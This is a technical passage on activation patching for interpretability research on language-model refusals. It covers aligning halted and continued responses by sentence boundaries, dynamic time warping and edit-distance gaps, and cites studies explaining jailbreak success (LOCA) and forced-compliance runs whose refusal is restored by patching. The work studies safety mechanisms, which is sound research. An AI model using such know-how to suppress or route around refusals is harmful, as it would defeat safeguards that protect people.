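Matching sentence ends is most useful if the model gathers information there. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) gave early evidence that models do this, using short stories about people's likes and dislikes. Replacing the states of "John hates parties," with those of "John loves parties," reduced the model's preference for the correct continuation by 75%. Patching the words alone reduced it by 38%, and patching the commas alone by 37%. The commas carried about half of the effect, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. But in a related test, patching full stops had only 0.29 times the effect of patching the words before them when no irrelevant text followed the statement.

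Chen and colleagues report a stronger pattern in logic problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". They patched between versions of a problem that differ in one truth value, in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the early layers, almost all of the effect was at the truth values that end the facts. It moved to the last token of the logical expression in the middle layers and to the last token of the question in the late layers.

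Two of these three results are weak evidence about boundaries. The truth value is the only token that differs between the two prompts, so an early-layer patch has to work there. The last token of the question is also the last token of the prompt, where a late-layer patch transfers the donor's answer regardless of the text. Only the middle-layer result is informative, because the expression is identical in both prompts and its last token still carried more of the effect than its other tokens. When Chen and colleagues put the expression before the facts, patching it transferred nothing, because the expression then came before the token that differed.

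The same problem affects one result in Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, then set the states of chosen tokens to zero. Full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and in none of Gemma's. But the question mark ends the prompt, and in GPT-2's last five layers it was sufficient by itself. This probably reflects where the model reads out its answer more than any special role of punctuation.

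Their patching test is more informative. They copied the state of the first full stop from one prompt into another and asked about a fact from the donor prompt. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that matched the donor jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the patch had little effect in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, patching the whole first sentence lost much of its effect by the same layer, which suggests that information had moved from the words to the full stop.

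#### Rhymes and line endings

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) has the clearest comparison between patching a boundary token and patching the word before it. Ma and Rui gave 14 models the first line of a rhyming couplet and let them write the second. They patched in a state from a line with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the newline after it, and counted how often the second line followed the donor line's rhyme. The table shows the results for four of the models with every layer patched at once.

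| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The newline mattered only in the largest Gemma model. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in that model, patching the last word was highly effective in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. The newline became the more effective position at about the same depth and peaked at 63% in layer 33. That figure comes from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Patching the last word with states from an unrelated sentence or with vectors of zeros almost never produced the donor's rhyme.

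Ma and Rui also trained linear probes to predict the rhyme from the newline's state. The probes worked well in the largest Qwen and Llama models, where patching the newline did almost nothing. So even if a probe can predict a halt from the state at a full stop, that isn't enough reason to patch there. The state may contain information from the preceding words that later tokens get directly from those words.

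Locating the boundary takes care because models tokenize it differently. Qwen3 and Llama-3 encode a comma followed by a newline as one token, while Gemma-3 uses two, and patching Gemma-3's comma had almost no effect. In recipes, a full stop within a paragraph and one at the end of a paragraph can be different tokens. Copying activations from one to the other also transfers information about whether a new paragraph follows.

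#### States before and after a sentence ends

Even if a boundary token carries no special signal, matching sentence ends can remove an unwanted difference. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measured how the states of Qwen3-4B change from word to word in English stories. At the last word of a sentence, the states varied along the largest number of local dimensions, and their path from word to word was straightest. The biggest change between consecutive states came at the start of the next sentence.

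He and colleagues did not patch anything, and their results are correlations in one model. Still, the correlations suggest that states at the end of a sentence differ from those in mid-sentence for reasons unrelated to refusal. Copying the state at the refusal's full stop onto "clean" would transfer those differences too. Patching one token away from the intended position could also matter more at a sentence boundary, because the states change most there.

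The third jam pair is good for testing a boundary. The halted run opens with "Here is the recipe you asked for." and the continued run with "Here is the recipe for plum jam." Both sentences end at position 17, so the patch needs no shift in position. The two full stops have different states because the words before them differ. The halt rate after the halted run's full stop is 85%. The experimenter would first resample after the continued run's full stop to check that its halt rate is lower, and then copy the state across.

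The rhyme results suggest running the same patch at position 16, from "for" to "jam", and comparing the two patches at every layer. If only the patch at the full stop works, the model has gathered the relevant information there. If only the patch at the word works, later tokens read from the word directly. As with a patch at the last shared token, the experimenter should also repeat the test with the next token forced.

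### Opening sentences that settle refusal

Every response has a first sentence, so its end is one of the few boundaries that two runs are certain to share. In reasoning models, the first sentence can also determine whether the model refuses. The evidence comes from resampling experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, who did not patch between runs or halt answers partway through.

They first checked whether the reasoning affects the response. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they sampled five reasoning traces and then five responses from each trace, and scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.21 across all responses to the same prompt and 0.11 across responses that also shared a reasoning trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the level of compliance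 was almost fully determined once the reasoning was complete.

They then looked for the point in the reasoning where the outcome became fixed. They chose 32 prompts per model where different traces led to opposite outcomes but responses to the same trace nearly always agreed. In the DeepSeek model, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's text, the variation in outcomes often disappeared after the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it declined more gradually.

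To test the opening sentence directly, they gave the model only that sentence and sampled 15 continuations. They repeated this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which imitates the same larger model. The average compliance scores for five openings to one prompt were:

| Opening sentence | Llama-8B, which wrote the sentences | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
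| 4 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The openings mean almost the same thing, yet some led to refusal nearly every time and others to compliance. On another prompt, however, two openings averaged 0.32 and 0.48 in the first model, with some continuations refusing and others complying. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts on which the reasoning determines the outcome, so these results don't show how often an opening sentence determines whether a model refuses in general.

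Qwen-7B produced similar outcomes when given only the first model's words, without access to its internal states. A patch at the end of the opening sentence might therefore only carry information about which words came before it.

As before, swapping the sentence as text gives the total effect to be explained. If copying the state of the final full stop from opening 3 into opening 2 lowered the compliance score from 0.98 to 0.60, the patch would account for (0.98 − 0.60) / 0.98 = 39% of the effect of swapping the full sentence.

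Yamaguchi and colleagues combined traces of different length by rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1. This linear interpolation, with the start and end as landmarks, can blur a sharp change. If the first sentence determines the outcome, the change comes a third of the way through a trace of three sentences but a ninth of the way through one of nine, so averaging the two makes it look gradual. Counting sentences from the start would keep the change at the same position in both. In GPT-OSS-20B, individual traces also changed gradually, so rescaling probably doesn't fully explain the gradual average there.

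### Matching three steps with nine

Suppose a halted run gives three numbered steps of a jam recipe and then refuses, while a continued run gives nine. The halted run's steps are washing the plums, stoning and chopping them, and boiling them with sugar. The continued run has more detailed steps, with stoning in step 3, chopping in step 4, and boiling in step 6. The experimenter could match the ends of steps between the two runs in at least four ways.

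| Step in the halted run | Counting from the start | Counting from the end | In proportion | By content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

Counting from the start compares states that follow the same number of steps, which suits the hypothesis that a model becomes more likely to stop the longer it has complied. Matching by content suits the hypothesis that a particular piece of information triggers the halt, because both states come just after the boiling step. Matching by content takes the most judgement and leaves steps 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 unmatched. Dynamic time warping, covered below, can automate this kind of ordered matching.

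Counting steps from the end and matching them by relative position both pair the halted run's third step with the last step of the recipe. The recipe is complete at that point, so the model is likely to end its turn with or without a patch. A halt there would be hard to distinguish from a normal ending.

Step numbers are another difficulty. The state at the end of step 3 probably encodes that the next step is number 4. If the experimenter copies it to the end of step 6, the model might write "4" again and repeat the middle of the recipe, which damages the response without halting it. Using unnumbered steps avoids the problem, as does matching steps by counting from the start.

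If the hypothesis doesn't favour one match, the experimenter can test several. Suppose the state from the end of step 3 causes halts at the ends of steps 3 and 6, but also at the ends of steps 2 and 5. The effect then doesn't depend on the exact match, and the state may carry a general tendency to stop. If the state causes a halt only after the boiling step, the halt more likely depends on the content of the recipe so far.

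#### The missing counterpart of a refusal

None of these matches covers the sentence that begins the refusal, because a continued run that contained such a sentence would be a halted run. In a schema, the refusal span would be empty in every continued example. Interpolation would still assign positions to the refusal, but only by pairing it with unrelated text, as it did with the deadline section.

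A missing counterpart matters less when the question is why a refusal begins, because the model predicts the first word of the refusal from the state just before it. In the third jam pair, that state is at the full stop at position 17, which does have a counterpart. By position 18, the model has already written "Sorry", so a state copied from there could stop the recipe simply because it contains the start of an apology.

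Patching in the other direction has a similar flaw. If the experimenter replaces the state of "Sorry" with that of "Wash", the patched model may continue with "the plums", but the word "Sorry" stays in the text. The test shows how easily patching can interrupt a refusal after its first word, not why the model started to refuse.

To study what keeps a refusal going, the experimenter could look for continued runs in which something else interrupts the recipe, such as a remark that the jam keeps for months, and the model then returns to the instructions. Matching the remark's first word with "Sorry" would separate refusing from merely interrupting the recipe. As with matched openings, sampling such remarks would be better than writing them by hand.

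## Stretching one generation onto the other

Matching sentences or steps leaves most tokens without a counterpart. To match token by token, an experimenter can repeat or skip tokens until the lengths are equal, align the two texts with gaps, or use dynamic time warping. The methods differ mainly in how they treat text with no counterpart, such as the refusal in a halted run.

### Repeating and skipping tokens

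The simplest method resizes one sequence to the length of the other. To spread $n$ donor tokens over $N$ recipient tokens, both counted from 0, the map is

$$m(r) = \left\lfloor \frac{r\,n}{N} \right\rfloor.$$

Stretching repeats some of the donor's states when the donor is shorter than the recipient and skips some when it is longer. The method is landmark interpolation with the two ends as the only landmarks, and it has the same weakness in free text. In the first jam pair, spreading the halted run's 8 tokens after the divergence point over the recipe's 36 puts the state of "cannot" on four tokens in a row, "them with sugar for". It also puts the halted run's end-of-turn state on both "dry jars." and the recipe's end-of-turn token.

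Resampling can misalign words that the two texts share. Both prompts in the second jam pair begin "Write a recipe for plum jam", but spreading the short prompt's 7 tokens over the long prompt's 13 puts the state of "recipe" on "jam" and the state of "jam" on both "this" and "week".

Nevertheless, resampling worked well in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. Kumar and Ahuja wanted to know why a model answers a rewritten harmful request after refusing the original. Their method, LOCA, uses the refused original as the donor and the rewritten request as the recipient. It copies small parts of the donor's states into the recipient's until the model's first token matches the first token of the original refusal.

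LOCA ignores the system text at the start of the prompt, where the states are identical. It resamples the states at the original request's instruction tokens to the length of the rewritten request, repeating or skipping whole states without blending them. The template tokens after the instruction are the same in every prompt, so LOCA matches those one to one.

Each patch changes one token along one direction. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a state as a large set of features, few of them active at once. For a feature with unit direction $v$, the patch is

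$$\tilde h_r = h_r + v\,v^{\top}\big(h^{\text{donor}}_{m(r)} - h_r\big).$$

To choose the token and the feature, LOCA estimates the effect of every possible patch:

$$d(r,v) = \big[\nabla_{h_r} L^{\top} v\big]\,\big[(h^{\text{donor}}_{m(r)} - h_r)^{\top} v\big].$$

Here $L$ is the KL divergence between the model's first-token predictions for the two prompts. LOCA applies the patch with the largest estimated reduction in $L$, recomputes the estimates, and repeats this up to 20 times.

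In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the refusal took about six patches on average. It took an average of 9 to 12 in two Gemma models and Qwen3-8B, at the layers where LOCA reliably succeeded. Two earlier methods, which average their gradients over all tokens, generally failed even after 20 patches. These results are based only on the first token, but Kumar and Ahuja also used an automated grader to evaluate full responses to 50 of the Llama prompts after 20 patches. Fewer responses were harmful with LOCA than with either earlier method.

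#### Random matching worked as well

Kumar and Ahuja repeated the Llama experiment with the instruction tokens matched in two other ways, at random and by high cosine similarity between their states. Both did about as well as resampling. Kumar and Ahuja call the random-matching result counterintuitive and suggest that most instruction tokens in the refused request have states in the same "safety" subspace, so that any of them can serve as the source for the patch.

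All three versions matched the template tokens one to one, and LOCA mostly chose template tokens in the middle layers, so how the instruction tokens were matched could make little difference there. This may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. But LOCA mostly chose instruction tokens in the early layers, so something else must explain the result there.

A patch can also work by removing a feature from the recipient instead of adding one from the donor. The paper lists all seven patches for one request, two in a middle layer and five in an early one. All four patches on instruction tokens weakened a feature, and the only two that strengthened one were on template tokens. If the rewritten request contains a feature that encourages compliance, almost any token of the original lacks it, so patching from a randomly matched token removes it just as well.

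Donor states from a harmless request would help separate the two explanations. They would also lack the features specific to the rewritten request, but they shouldn't carry a safety signal. If they restored refusal too, removal of those features would be the better explanation.

Matching may still matter between halted and continued responses, despite LOCA's result. LOCA patches prompt tokens only along selected directions, leaving the rest of each state unchanged. A full-state patch on response tokens also copies the donor's current word and its prediction of the next one, so a random match would probably be much more disruptive.

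### Alignment with gaps

Edit-distance alignment can leave tokens unmatched. Let $c(i,j)$ be the cost of matching donor token $i$ with recipient token $j$, and let $g$ be the cost of leaving one token unmatched. The lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ donor tokens with the first $j$ recipient tokens is

$$E(i,j) = \min\begin{cases} E(i-1,j-1) + c(i,j) \\ E(i-1,j) + g \\ E(i,j-1) + g \end{cases}$$

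with $E(0,0)=0$, $E(i,0)=ig$ and $E(0,j)=jg$. The first option matches the two tokens, the second leaves the donor token unmatched, and the third leaves the recipient token unmatched. A program fills in a table of these values and then traces the cheapest choices back from the last cell. The matches keep the order of both texts, and each token has at most one partner. The experimenter patches only the matched positions.

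This method works well on the shared parts of the second jam pair. If matching identical tokens adds no penalty, the alignment leaves the six framing tokens unmatched and pairs everything from the end of the prompt to "recipe". This gives the map $m(r) = r - 6$ without any landmarks.

After the divergence point, the alignment has few shared tokens to match. In the first jam pair, the refusal and the recipe share only a comma, a full stop and the end-of-turn token. If an alignment matches all three, it pairs the refusal's full stop with the recipe's last full stop, although one ends a refusal and the other ends a complete set of instructions.

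The penalties determine whether the rest of the refusal is matched. Leaving two tokens unmatched adds a penalty of $2g$, so "cannot" is sure to stay unmatched only if the penalty for pairing it with a different word is greater than that. Levenshtein distance assigns a penalty of 1 to each substitution, insertion or deletion. With those penalties, the alignment pairs all five words of "but I cannot share it" with unrelated words near the end of the recipe. For example, "cannot" could be paired with "hot".

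*Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) uses a version from biology, the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, to merge several sampled responses to the same prompt. It maximises a score instead of minimising a cost, with +1 for a match, −2 for a mismatch and −1 for each word in a gap. Pairing two different words therefore scores the same as leaving both unpaired, so the program's rule for ties would decide whether "cannot" is paired with another word. For patching, a mismatch penalty above 2 would be safer.

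Ghosh and colleagues' data give an idea of how much text such responses share, although their study involved no patching. When they aligned sets of five biographies of the same person, each set had an average of seven passages in common, with 7.7 words per passage. Only stopwords (common words such as "the") appeared in 28% of the shared passages, and a match on those is weak evidence that two positions have the same role. Halted and continued responses probably share even less after they diverge.

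### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) started as a way to align speech spoken at different speeds. It lets one item match several, so a short sequence can stretch to cover a long one. Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, use it to keep a robot in step with a planned movement, and give the standard recurrence:

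$$D(i,j) = \min\begin{cases} D(i-1,j-1) \\ D(i-1,j) \\ D(i,j-1) \end{cases} \; + \; c(i,j).$$

The value of $D(0,0)$ is 0, and every other cell in row 0 or column 0 is infinite. Here $c(i,j)$ is the distance between the two items, and the list of matched pairs is the warping path. The path must satisfy three constraints:

- **Boundary:** it starts at the first item of both sequences and ends at the last item of both.
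- **Monotonicity:** it never moves backwards in either sequence.
- **Continuity:** each step advances each sequence by at most one item.

Together they give every token at least one partner, including every token of a refusal.

#### A worked example

Suppose a single number describes each state. The donor has the values 0, 1 and 9, where 9 is the refusal and the others are content tokens. The recipient has four content tokens with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the distance is the absolute difference, the recurrence gives these cumulative costs:

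| Donor value | Recipient 0 | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 | Recipient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 (refusal) | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

With both ends fixed, the total distance is 7, shown in the bottom right cell. The path is 0–0, 1–1, 1–2, 9–3, with distances 0, 0, 1 and 6. DTW matches the refusal to the recipient's last content token only because both come last. As with truncation, a patch along this path would write the refusal itself into the recipe.

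If the refusal can stay unmatched, the path can end one row higher, where the cost is 3. The donor's 1 then matches the recipient's 1, 2 and 3.

#### Which end to free

DTW has to be free to leave the end of the donor unmatched. The sub-sequence version in *Dynamic Boundary Time Warping for Sub-sequence Matching with Few Examples* (2020) instead matches the whole of the shorter sequence to some part of the longer one. The halted run is usually the shorter, so its refusal would still have to be matched to something in the continued run, and the cost in the worked example would stay at 7.

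*Estimating the Reliability of Dynamic Time Warping Alignments Using Circumstantial Evidence* (Pratapneni, Yuan and Tsai, 2026) uses a more flexible variant, FlexDTW. A path can start or end partway through either sequence, as long as it starts at the beginning of at least one and reaches the end of at least one. To compare paths fairly, FlexDTW divides each path's cost by the total number of positions the path advances in the two sequences. With the steps used above, the path without the refusal scores 3/4 = 0.75 and the path with it scores 7/5 = 1.4, so FlexDTW would leave out the refusal.

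The alignment path must still reach the end of one sequence. If it skips the refusal, it must cover the rest of the recipe, so the last matched donor state overwrites every remaining recipe state.

Gaps avoid this. With $g = 1$, the edit-distance alignment of the same numbers with the smallest total distance matches 0–0 and 1–1 and leaves the donor's 9 and the recipient's 2 and 3 unmatched. Its total is 3, while the smallest total for an alignment that matches the refusal is 7. The halted run usually ends with a refusal that the continued run lacks, and the continued run with instructions that the halted run never reaches. Gaps can leave out both endings. The patch then tests whether the states before the refusal can cause a halt, which is usually what the experimenter wants to know.

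Common restrictions on DTW suit these runs badly. Pratapneni and colleagues allow only steps that stretch a sequence to at most twice its length. The first jam pair has lengths of 8 and 36 after the divergence point, so no path satisfies this limit. The Sakoe–Chiba band, which limits the difference between matched indices to a width $w$, must have a width of at least 28 to include the final pair, and it then rules out only 28 of the 288 possible pairs.

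#### Checking a path

The main contribution of Pratapneni and colleagues is a test of which parts of a path to trust. They align two recordings with ordinary DTW, then realign short sections of the path with free ends. If the new path agrees with the old one, that part is probably reliable. In the worked example, freeing the ends changes only one of the four pairs, the one with the refusal.

They tested this on recordings of Chopin mazurkas with parts replaced by other mazurkas. A reliable point on the path scored higher than an unreliable one about 97% of the time. But their sections were about seven seconds long, or 300 audio frames. A refusal of a few tokens would need much shorter sections, and a check on so few matches would be noisier.

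No published study appears to patch along a warping path between two responses. The closest patching design is the landmark interpolation in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, which maps between prompts and doesn't use their states to choose the matches.

*Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) warps machine-written continuations onto human ones, but it matches them by how predictable and repetitive the text is as it grows. Across 250 machine continuations, similarity to human texts on the repetition measure after warping had a correlation of 0.54 with human quality ratings. The final value of that measure alone reached 0.51, a difference well within the uncertainty, so warping did not clearly improve on this much simpler comparison.

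### When warping hides the effect

DTW needs a distance, and the obvious choice is the distance between the states that the experimenter plans to patch. This makes the experiment circular. At recipient position $r$, a full-state patch changes the state by

$$\delta_r = h^{\text{donor}}_{m(r)} - h^{\text{recipient}}_r.$$

DTW picks the path with the smallest total distance between matched states, so it picks pairs for which $\delta_r$ is small. For small changes, the effect on an outcome $M$ is roughly

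$$\Delta M \approx \sum_r \nabla_{h_r} M^{\top} \delta_r, \qquad |\Delta M| \lesssim \sum_r \|\nabla_{h_r} M\|\,\|\delta_r\|.$$

The smaller the changes, the less effect the patch can have. A null result may then come from the choice of pairs, even if the donor's states contain the cause of the halt.

Suppose one number measures how ready the model is to stop after each step of a recipe. In the halted run the values are 0, 1 and 5, and the model refuses after the third step. In the continued run they are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 5, and the model finishes normally after the fifth. Dynamic time warping aligns the runs with zero total distance by matching the halted run's 0 to all three zeros, its 1 to the 1 and its 5 to the 5. Patching the halted run's values into the continued run along this alignment replaces every value with an equal one, so it has no effect. If the experimenter instead matches steps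 by counting from the start, the 5 replaces the 0 at the continued run's third step, and the model might well stop there.

Statisticians who align curves have a related problem called pinching, in which a warp hides part of a real difference in height by distorting time. Wu (2026), in *Sobolev-Regularized Objective Functions for Robust Pairwise Alignment of Functional Data*, illustrates it with two triangular waves that rise and fall together, one twice as high as the other. The waves are already aligned in time and need no warping, but an unrestricted warp holds the lower wave at its peak for the half of the time span in which the taller wave is above that height. This reduces the ordinary squared distance between them from 1/3 to 1/6.

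Penalising warping can prevent extreme distortion, but it doesn't remove the circularity. Wu penalises sharp changes in the speed of the warp, and *Amercing* (2021) adds a fixed penalty for every move that advances only one sequence. In the recipe example, any path that aligns three steps with five must include at least two such moves. The path with no effect has exactly two, so the penalty in *Amercing* would still select it.

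#### Aligning on the text

A better remedy is to choose the pairs without looking at the states to be patched. *TokenTiming* (2025) applies DTW to the tokens themselves, using the Levenshtein distance between their spellings to measure how poorly two tokens match. This lets a small model draft text for a larger model that splits words differently. Spelling is a good guide there because both token sequences represent the same text. It would work poorly for the jam pair, since "but" in the refusal and "out" in the recipe differ by only one letter.

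For halted and continued responses, it makes more sense to align on meaning. A person or a separate model can label what each sentence does, such as washing the fruit or boiling it, and the alignment can match those labels, leaving gaps where a sentence has no counterpart. The match would then depend on the recipe's instructions and not on how ready the model is to stop. The experimenter should fix the labels and alignment penalties before seeing any patching results, because trying several alignments and reporting the one with the largest effect would introduce the opposite bias.

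#### Aligning at another layer

The experimenter can also compute the path at one layer and patch at another. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, reused a path across layers, but only to compare states. They gave models the same questions as speech and as text, and used DTW to match the many speech frames to the fewer text tokens. They computed the path at layer 10 for one set of questions and layer 20 for the other, then used the same path to compare states at all the other layers.

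For Qwen2.5-Omni, they tested how much the choice of layer affected the results by computing the path at layers 0, 5, 10 and 20, where layer 0 is the input to the first transformer layer. Using each path, they then found the text layer that best matched each speech layer and fitted a straight line to these matches. The fit was worse with the path from layer 0 ($R^2$ of 0.75 or less) than with the path from any of the higher layers (0.80 or more).

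This pattern held for both cosine distance and Euclidean distance on standardised states. A Sakoe–Chiba band of width 64 did not change the results.

So the choice of layer seems to matter less above the input, but these figures come from a comparison between layers and don't show how many token matches changed. The weakness of layer 0 may also be specific to speech, because speech and text enter the model through different pathways. For two texts, using layer 0 amounts to comparing the tokens themselves, which avoids the circularity but can't distinguish one full stop from another.

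Computing distances at a different layer from the patch only weakens the circularity. Each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves much of the earlier content there, so states that are close at layer 10 may still be close at layer 15. An earlier layer is safer if the signal that causes the halt forms between that layer and the patched one. For a direction patch, the experimenter could also remove the chosen direction from all states before computing distances. DTW then can't match the runs on that direction, although it may still match them on other features that vary with it.

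Similar states also don't guarantee that two positions have the same role. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the states for speech and text became similar in the middle layers, yet on one benchmark the model answered 72.7% of questions correctly from text and 59.9% from speech. In the late layers, its preference for the correct answer over the alternatives also differed between speech and text. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't necessarily use geometrically similar states in the same way.

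### When several positions match one

A warping path often assigns several donor states to one recipient position, but the patch can write only one vector there. Hsu and colleagues averaged the speech frames that shared a text token. When they repeated the analysis with only the middle frame of each group, speech and text were still similar in the middle layers. This suggests that choosing between the average and a single frame matters little for measuring similarity, but patching is more sensitive to that choice.

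Averaging weakens anything that only some of the states contain. If one of four states carries a refusal signal, the average has a quarter of it. The average can also be unusually short, since four perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an average of length 0.5. Rescaling restores the length but not the signal's strength relative to everything else. Using the last state of the group avoids both problems, and attention has given that state access to all the tokens before it. The experimenter can also patch each donor state in a separate run, as Mehrafarin and colleagues did with chains of thought.

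*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a mix of these approaches. It finds a small set of directions that represent a grammatical property and swaps the states only along those directions. When a phrase has several tokens, the study intervenes on their pooled representation. When two slots in its sentence template merge into one token, as "que" and "il" do in the French "qu'il", it tests the intervention for each slot separately at that token.

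Copying one donor state onto several recipient positions needs as much care as the opposite case. If the experimenter copies the state of "cannot" onto four tokens of the recipe at a late layer, all four positions predict "share". In a cache patch, the experimenter also has to rotate each copy of the key to match its position. Patching only the last of the four positions keeps more of the recipient's text intact and makes a halt easier to interpret.

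If the signal is likely to be spread over a whole sentence, the experimenter can avoid matching tokens within it. Let $\bar h^{\text{donor}}$ and $\bar h^{\text{recipient}}$ be the average states of the two sentences. Then add the same vector to every token of the recipient's sentence:

$$h_r \leftarrow h_r + \big(\bar h^{\text{donor}} - \bar h^{\text{recipient}}\big).$$

If the donor values are 4 and 6 and the recipient values are 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 5 and 2, so we add 3 to each recipient value to get 4, 5 and 6. The recipient now has the donor's average but keeps the differences between its own tokens. This works for sentences of any length, but averaging dilutes a donor signal that sits at a single token, such as the full stop.

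## Patching several positions and comparing with control patches

A halt may depend on several tokens at once. If two positions both have to signal a refusal, as in the AND gate described earlier, copying either state alone does nothing. One copied state may also be too weak to outweigh the unpatched tokens that favor continuing the recipe. Patching several positions helps with both problems, but it disturbs the model more, and that disturbance alone can cut a response short. The results therefore need to be compared with those of control patches, which disturb the model just as much but lack the information being tested.

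### Position, width and strength

Let $\delta_r$ be the donor's state minus the recipient's state at position $r$. A patch of strength $\alpha$ over a set of positions $P$ is

$$h_r \leftarrow h_r + \alpha\,\delta_r \quad \text{for } r \in P.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is a full-state patch. The width is the number of positions in $P$, and one measure of the total disturbance is

$$\|\Delta\| = \alpha \sqrt{\sum_{r \in P} \|\delta_r\|^2}.$$

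If every difference vector has length 10, the whole patch has a Euclidean norm of 10 when it covers one position and 20 when it covers four. Keeping the norm at 10 across four positions would mean halving the strength at each, which could make the patch too weak to work at any of them. No single comparison changes only the number of positions, so the experimenter should run the four-position patch at both full and half strength.

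Hu and colleagues found that refusals became more frequent when they widened the patch across tokens or layers. They had no control patch of equal width, so the increase could come from extra refusal information, extra disturbance or both.

Patching every position where two runs differ is nearly the same as swapping the text. In the third jam pair, the opening sentences differ only at positions 14 to 17. If the experimenter replaces all four states after layer 15, every position in that layer has the donor's state, and the halt rate would probably be close to the donor's 85%, whichever of the four positions matters. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) includes the same caveat, that patching the two tokens that differ between its prompts comes close to replacing the input in early layers.

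In *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio-language models use tone of voice, copying the state at the answer position moved the output in opposite directions depending on which recording was the donor. Copying the states at all positions often lost this pattern and could even shift the output the wrong way. That shouldn't happen if the two recordings had the same number of tokens, because replacing all the states in a layer should reproduce the donor's output. Perhaps the recordings differed in length, so the wider patch put many states at the wrong positions.

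#### Matching the strength of two patches

A fair control has the same strength as the patch under test. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, compare several ways to match strength. Three of them are useful here, with $u_r$ for the control's vector at position $r$:

- **Total norm:** multiply every $u_r$ by the same factor, so that the control's total disturbance equals that of the tested patch.
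- **Norm at each position:** multiply each $u_r$ by $\|\delta_r\| / \|u_r\|$.
- **Change in output:** multiply every $u_r$ by the same factor, chosen so that both patches change the next-token distribution by the same KL divergence.

Suppose the tested patch has norms 3 and 4 at two positions, and the control has norms 4 and 3. Both have a total norm of 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²), so rescaling the control to match the total norm leaves it unchanged. But the control is still a third too large at the first position and a quarter too small at the second.

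Zhang, Liu and colleagues used patches that change a grammatical choice, such as whether a model continues with "is" or "are". They built alternative versions of each patch from the same features and checked whether these had the same effect as the original. On 304 new inputs in a Llama model, the original made the donor's answer win 175 times. An alternative with the same total norm lost 11 of these wins and gained 1 new one. An alternative matched on the change in output agreed with the original on every input. On 24 inputs about grammatical gender, however, matching the patches at each position gave the closest agreement. The two patches pointed in nearly the same direction there but spread their strength differently over the positions.

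For halts, matching the norm at each position seems the safest default. A random vector may barely change the next token, and scaling it up enough to change that token could damage the rest of the response.

### Early and late positions in a forced response

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested position and strength separately for refusal. Kwon is an independent researcher, and the main patching tests use only two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). The compliant runs began with a forced opening, which lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The patches tested whether refusal came back, so these runs are only a rough model of a natural halt.

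Kwon got the largest effect by writing the average state from the end of harmful prompts over the state at the start of the response. The model then refused 100% of the time at nearly every layer tested. But the control patch, the average state from the end of benign prompts, had the same effect. Kwon concludes that the patch works by disrupting the forced continuation. A more specific possibility is that either patch makes the model start its response again, because both states come from the end of a prompt, where the model is about to respond. The harmful request is still in the context, so the model would then refuse.

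Kwon then added only a harm direction, taken from a probe that separates harmful from benign prompts, at every response position. At layer 12, this restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same size. At layer 8, with a higher strength, the figures were 33% and 16%. Individual random directions restored refusal in anywhere from 0% to 60% of cases, and at layer 8, four of the 24 did better than the harm direction. A comparison with only one random direction could therefore have made the harm direction look much more effective than a random one, or less effective.

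#### Where the direction has to go

Kwon used a fixed window of 22 positions (the forced opening and 18 generated tokens) to separate position from strength. The third column below gives the total strength over the first 11 positions.

| Positions patched | Strength at each | Sum over the first half | Refusal restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 1 | 11 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 11 | 42% |
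| First half | 2 | 22 | 47% |
| Second half | 2 | 0 | 6% |
| Whole response | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0% |
| Every other position | 1 | about 5.5 | 1% |
| Every other position | 2 | about 11 | 48% |

Patching only the start of the response restored refusal in 9% of cases. Patching the first half was as effective as patching the whole response, while patching the second half had almost no effect, even at double strength.

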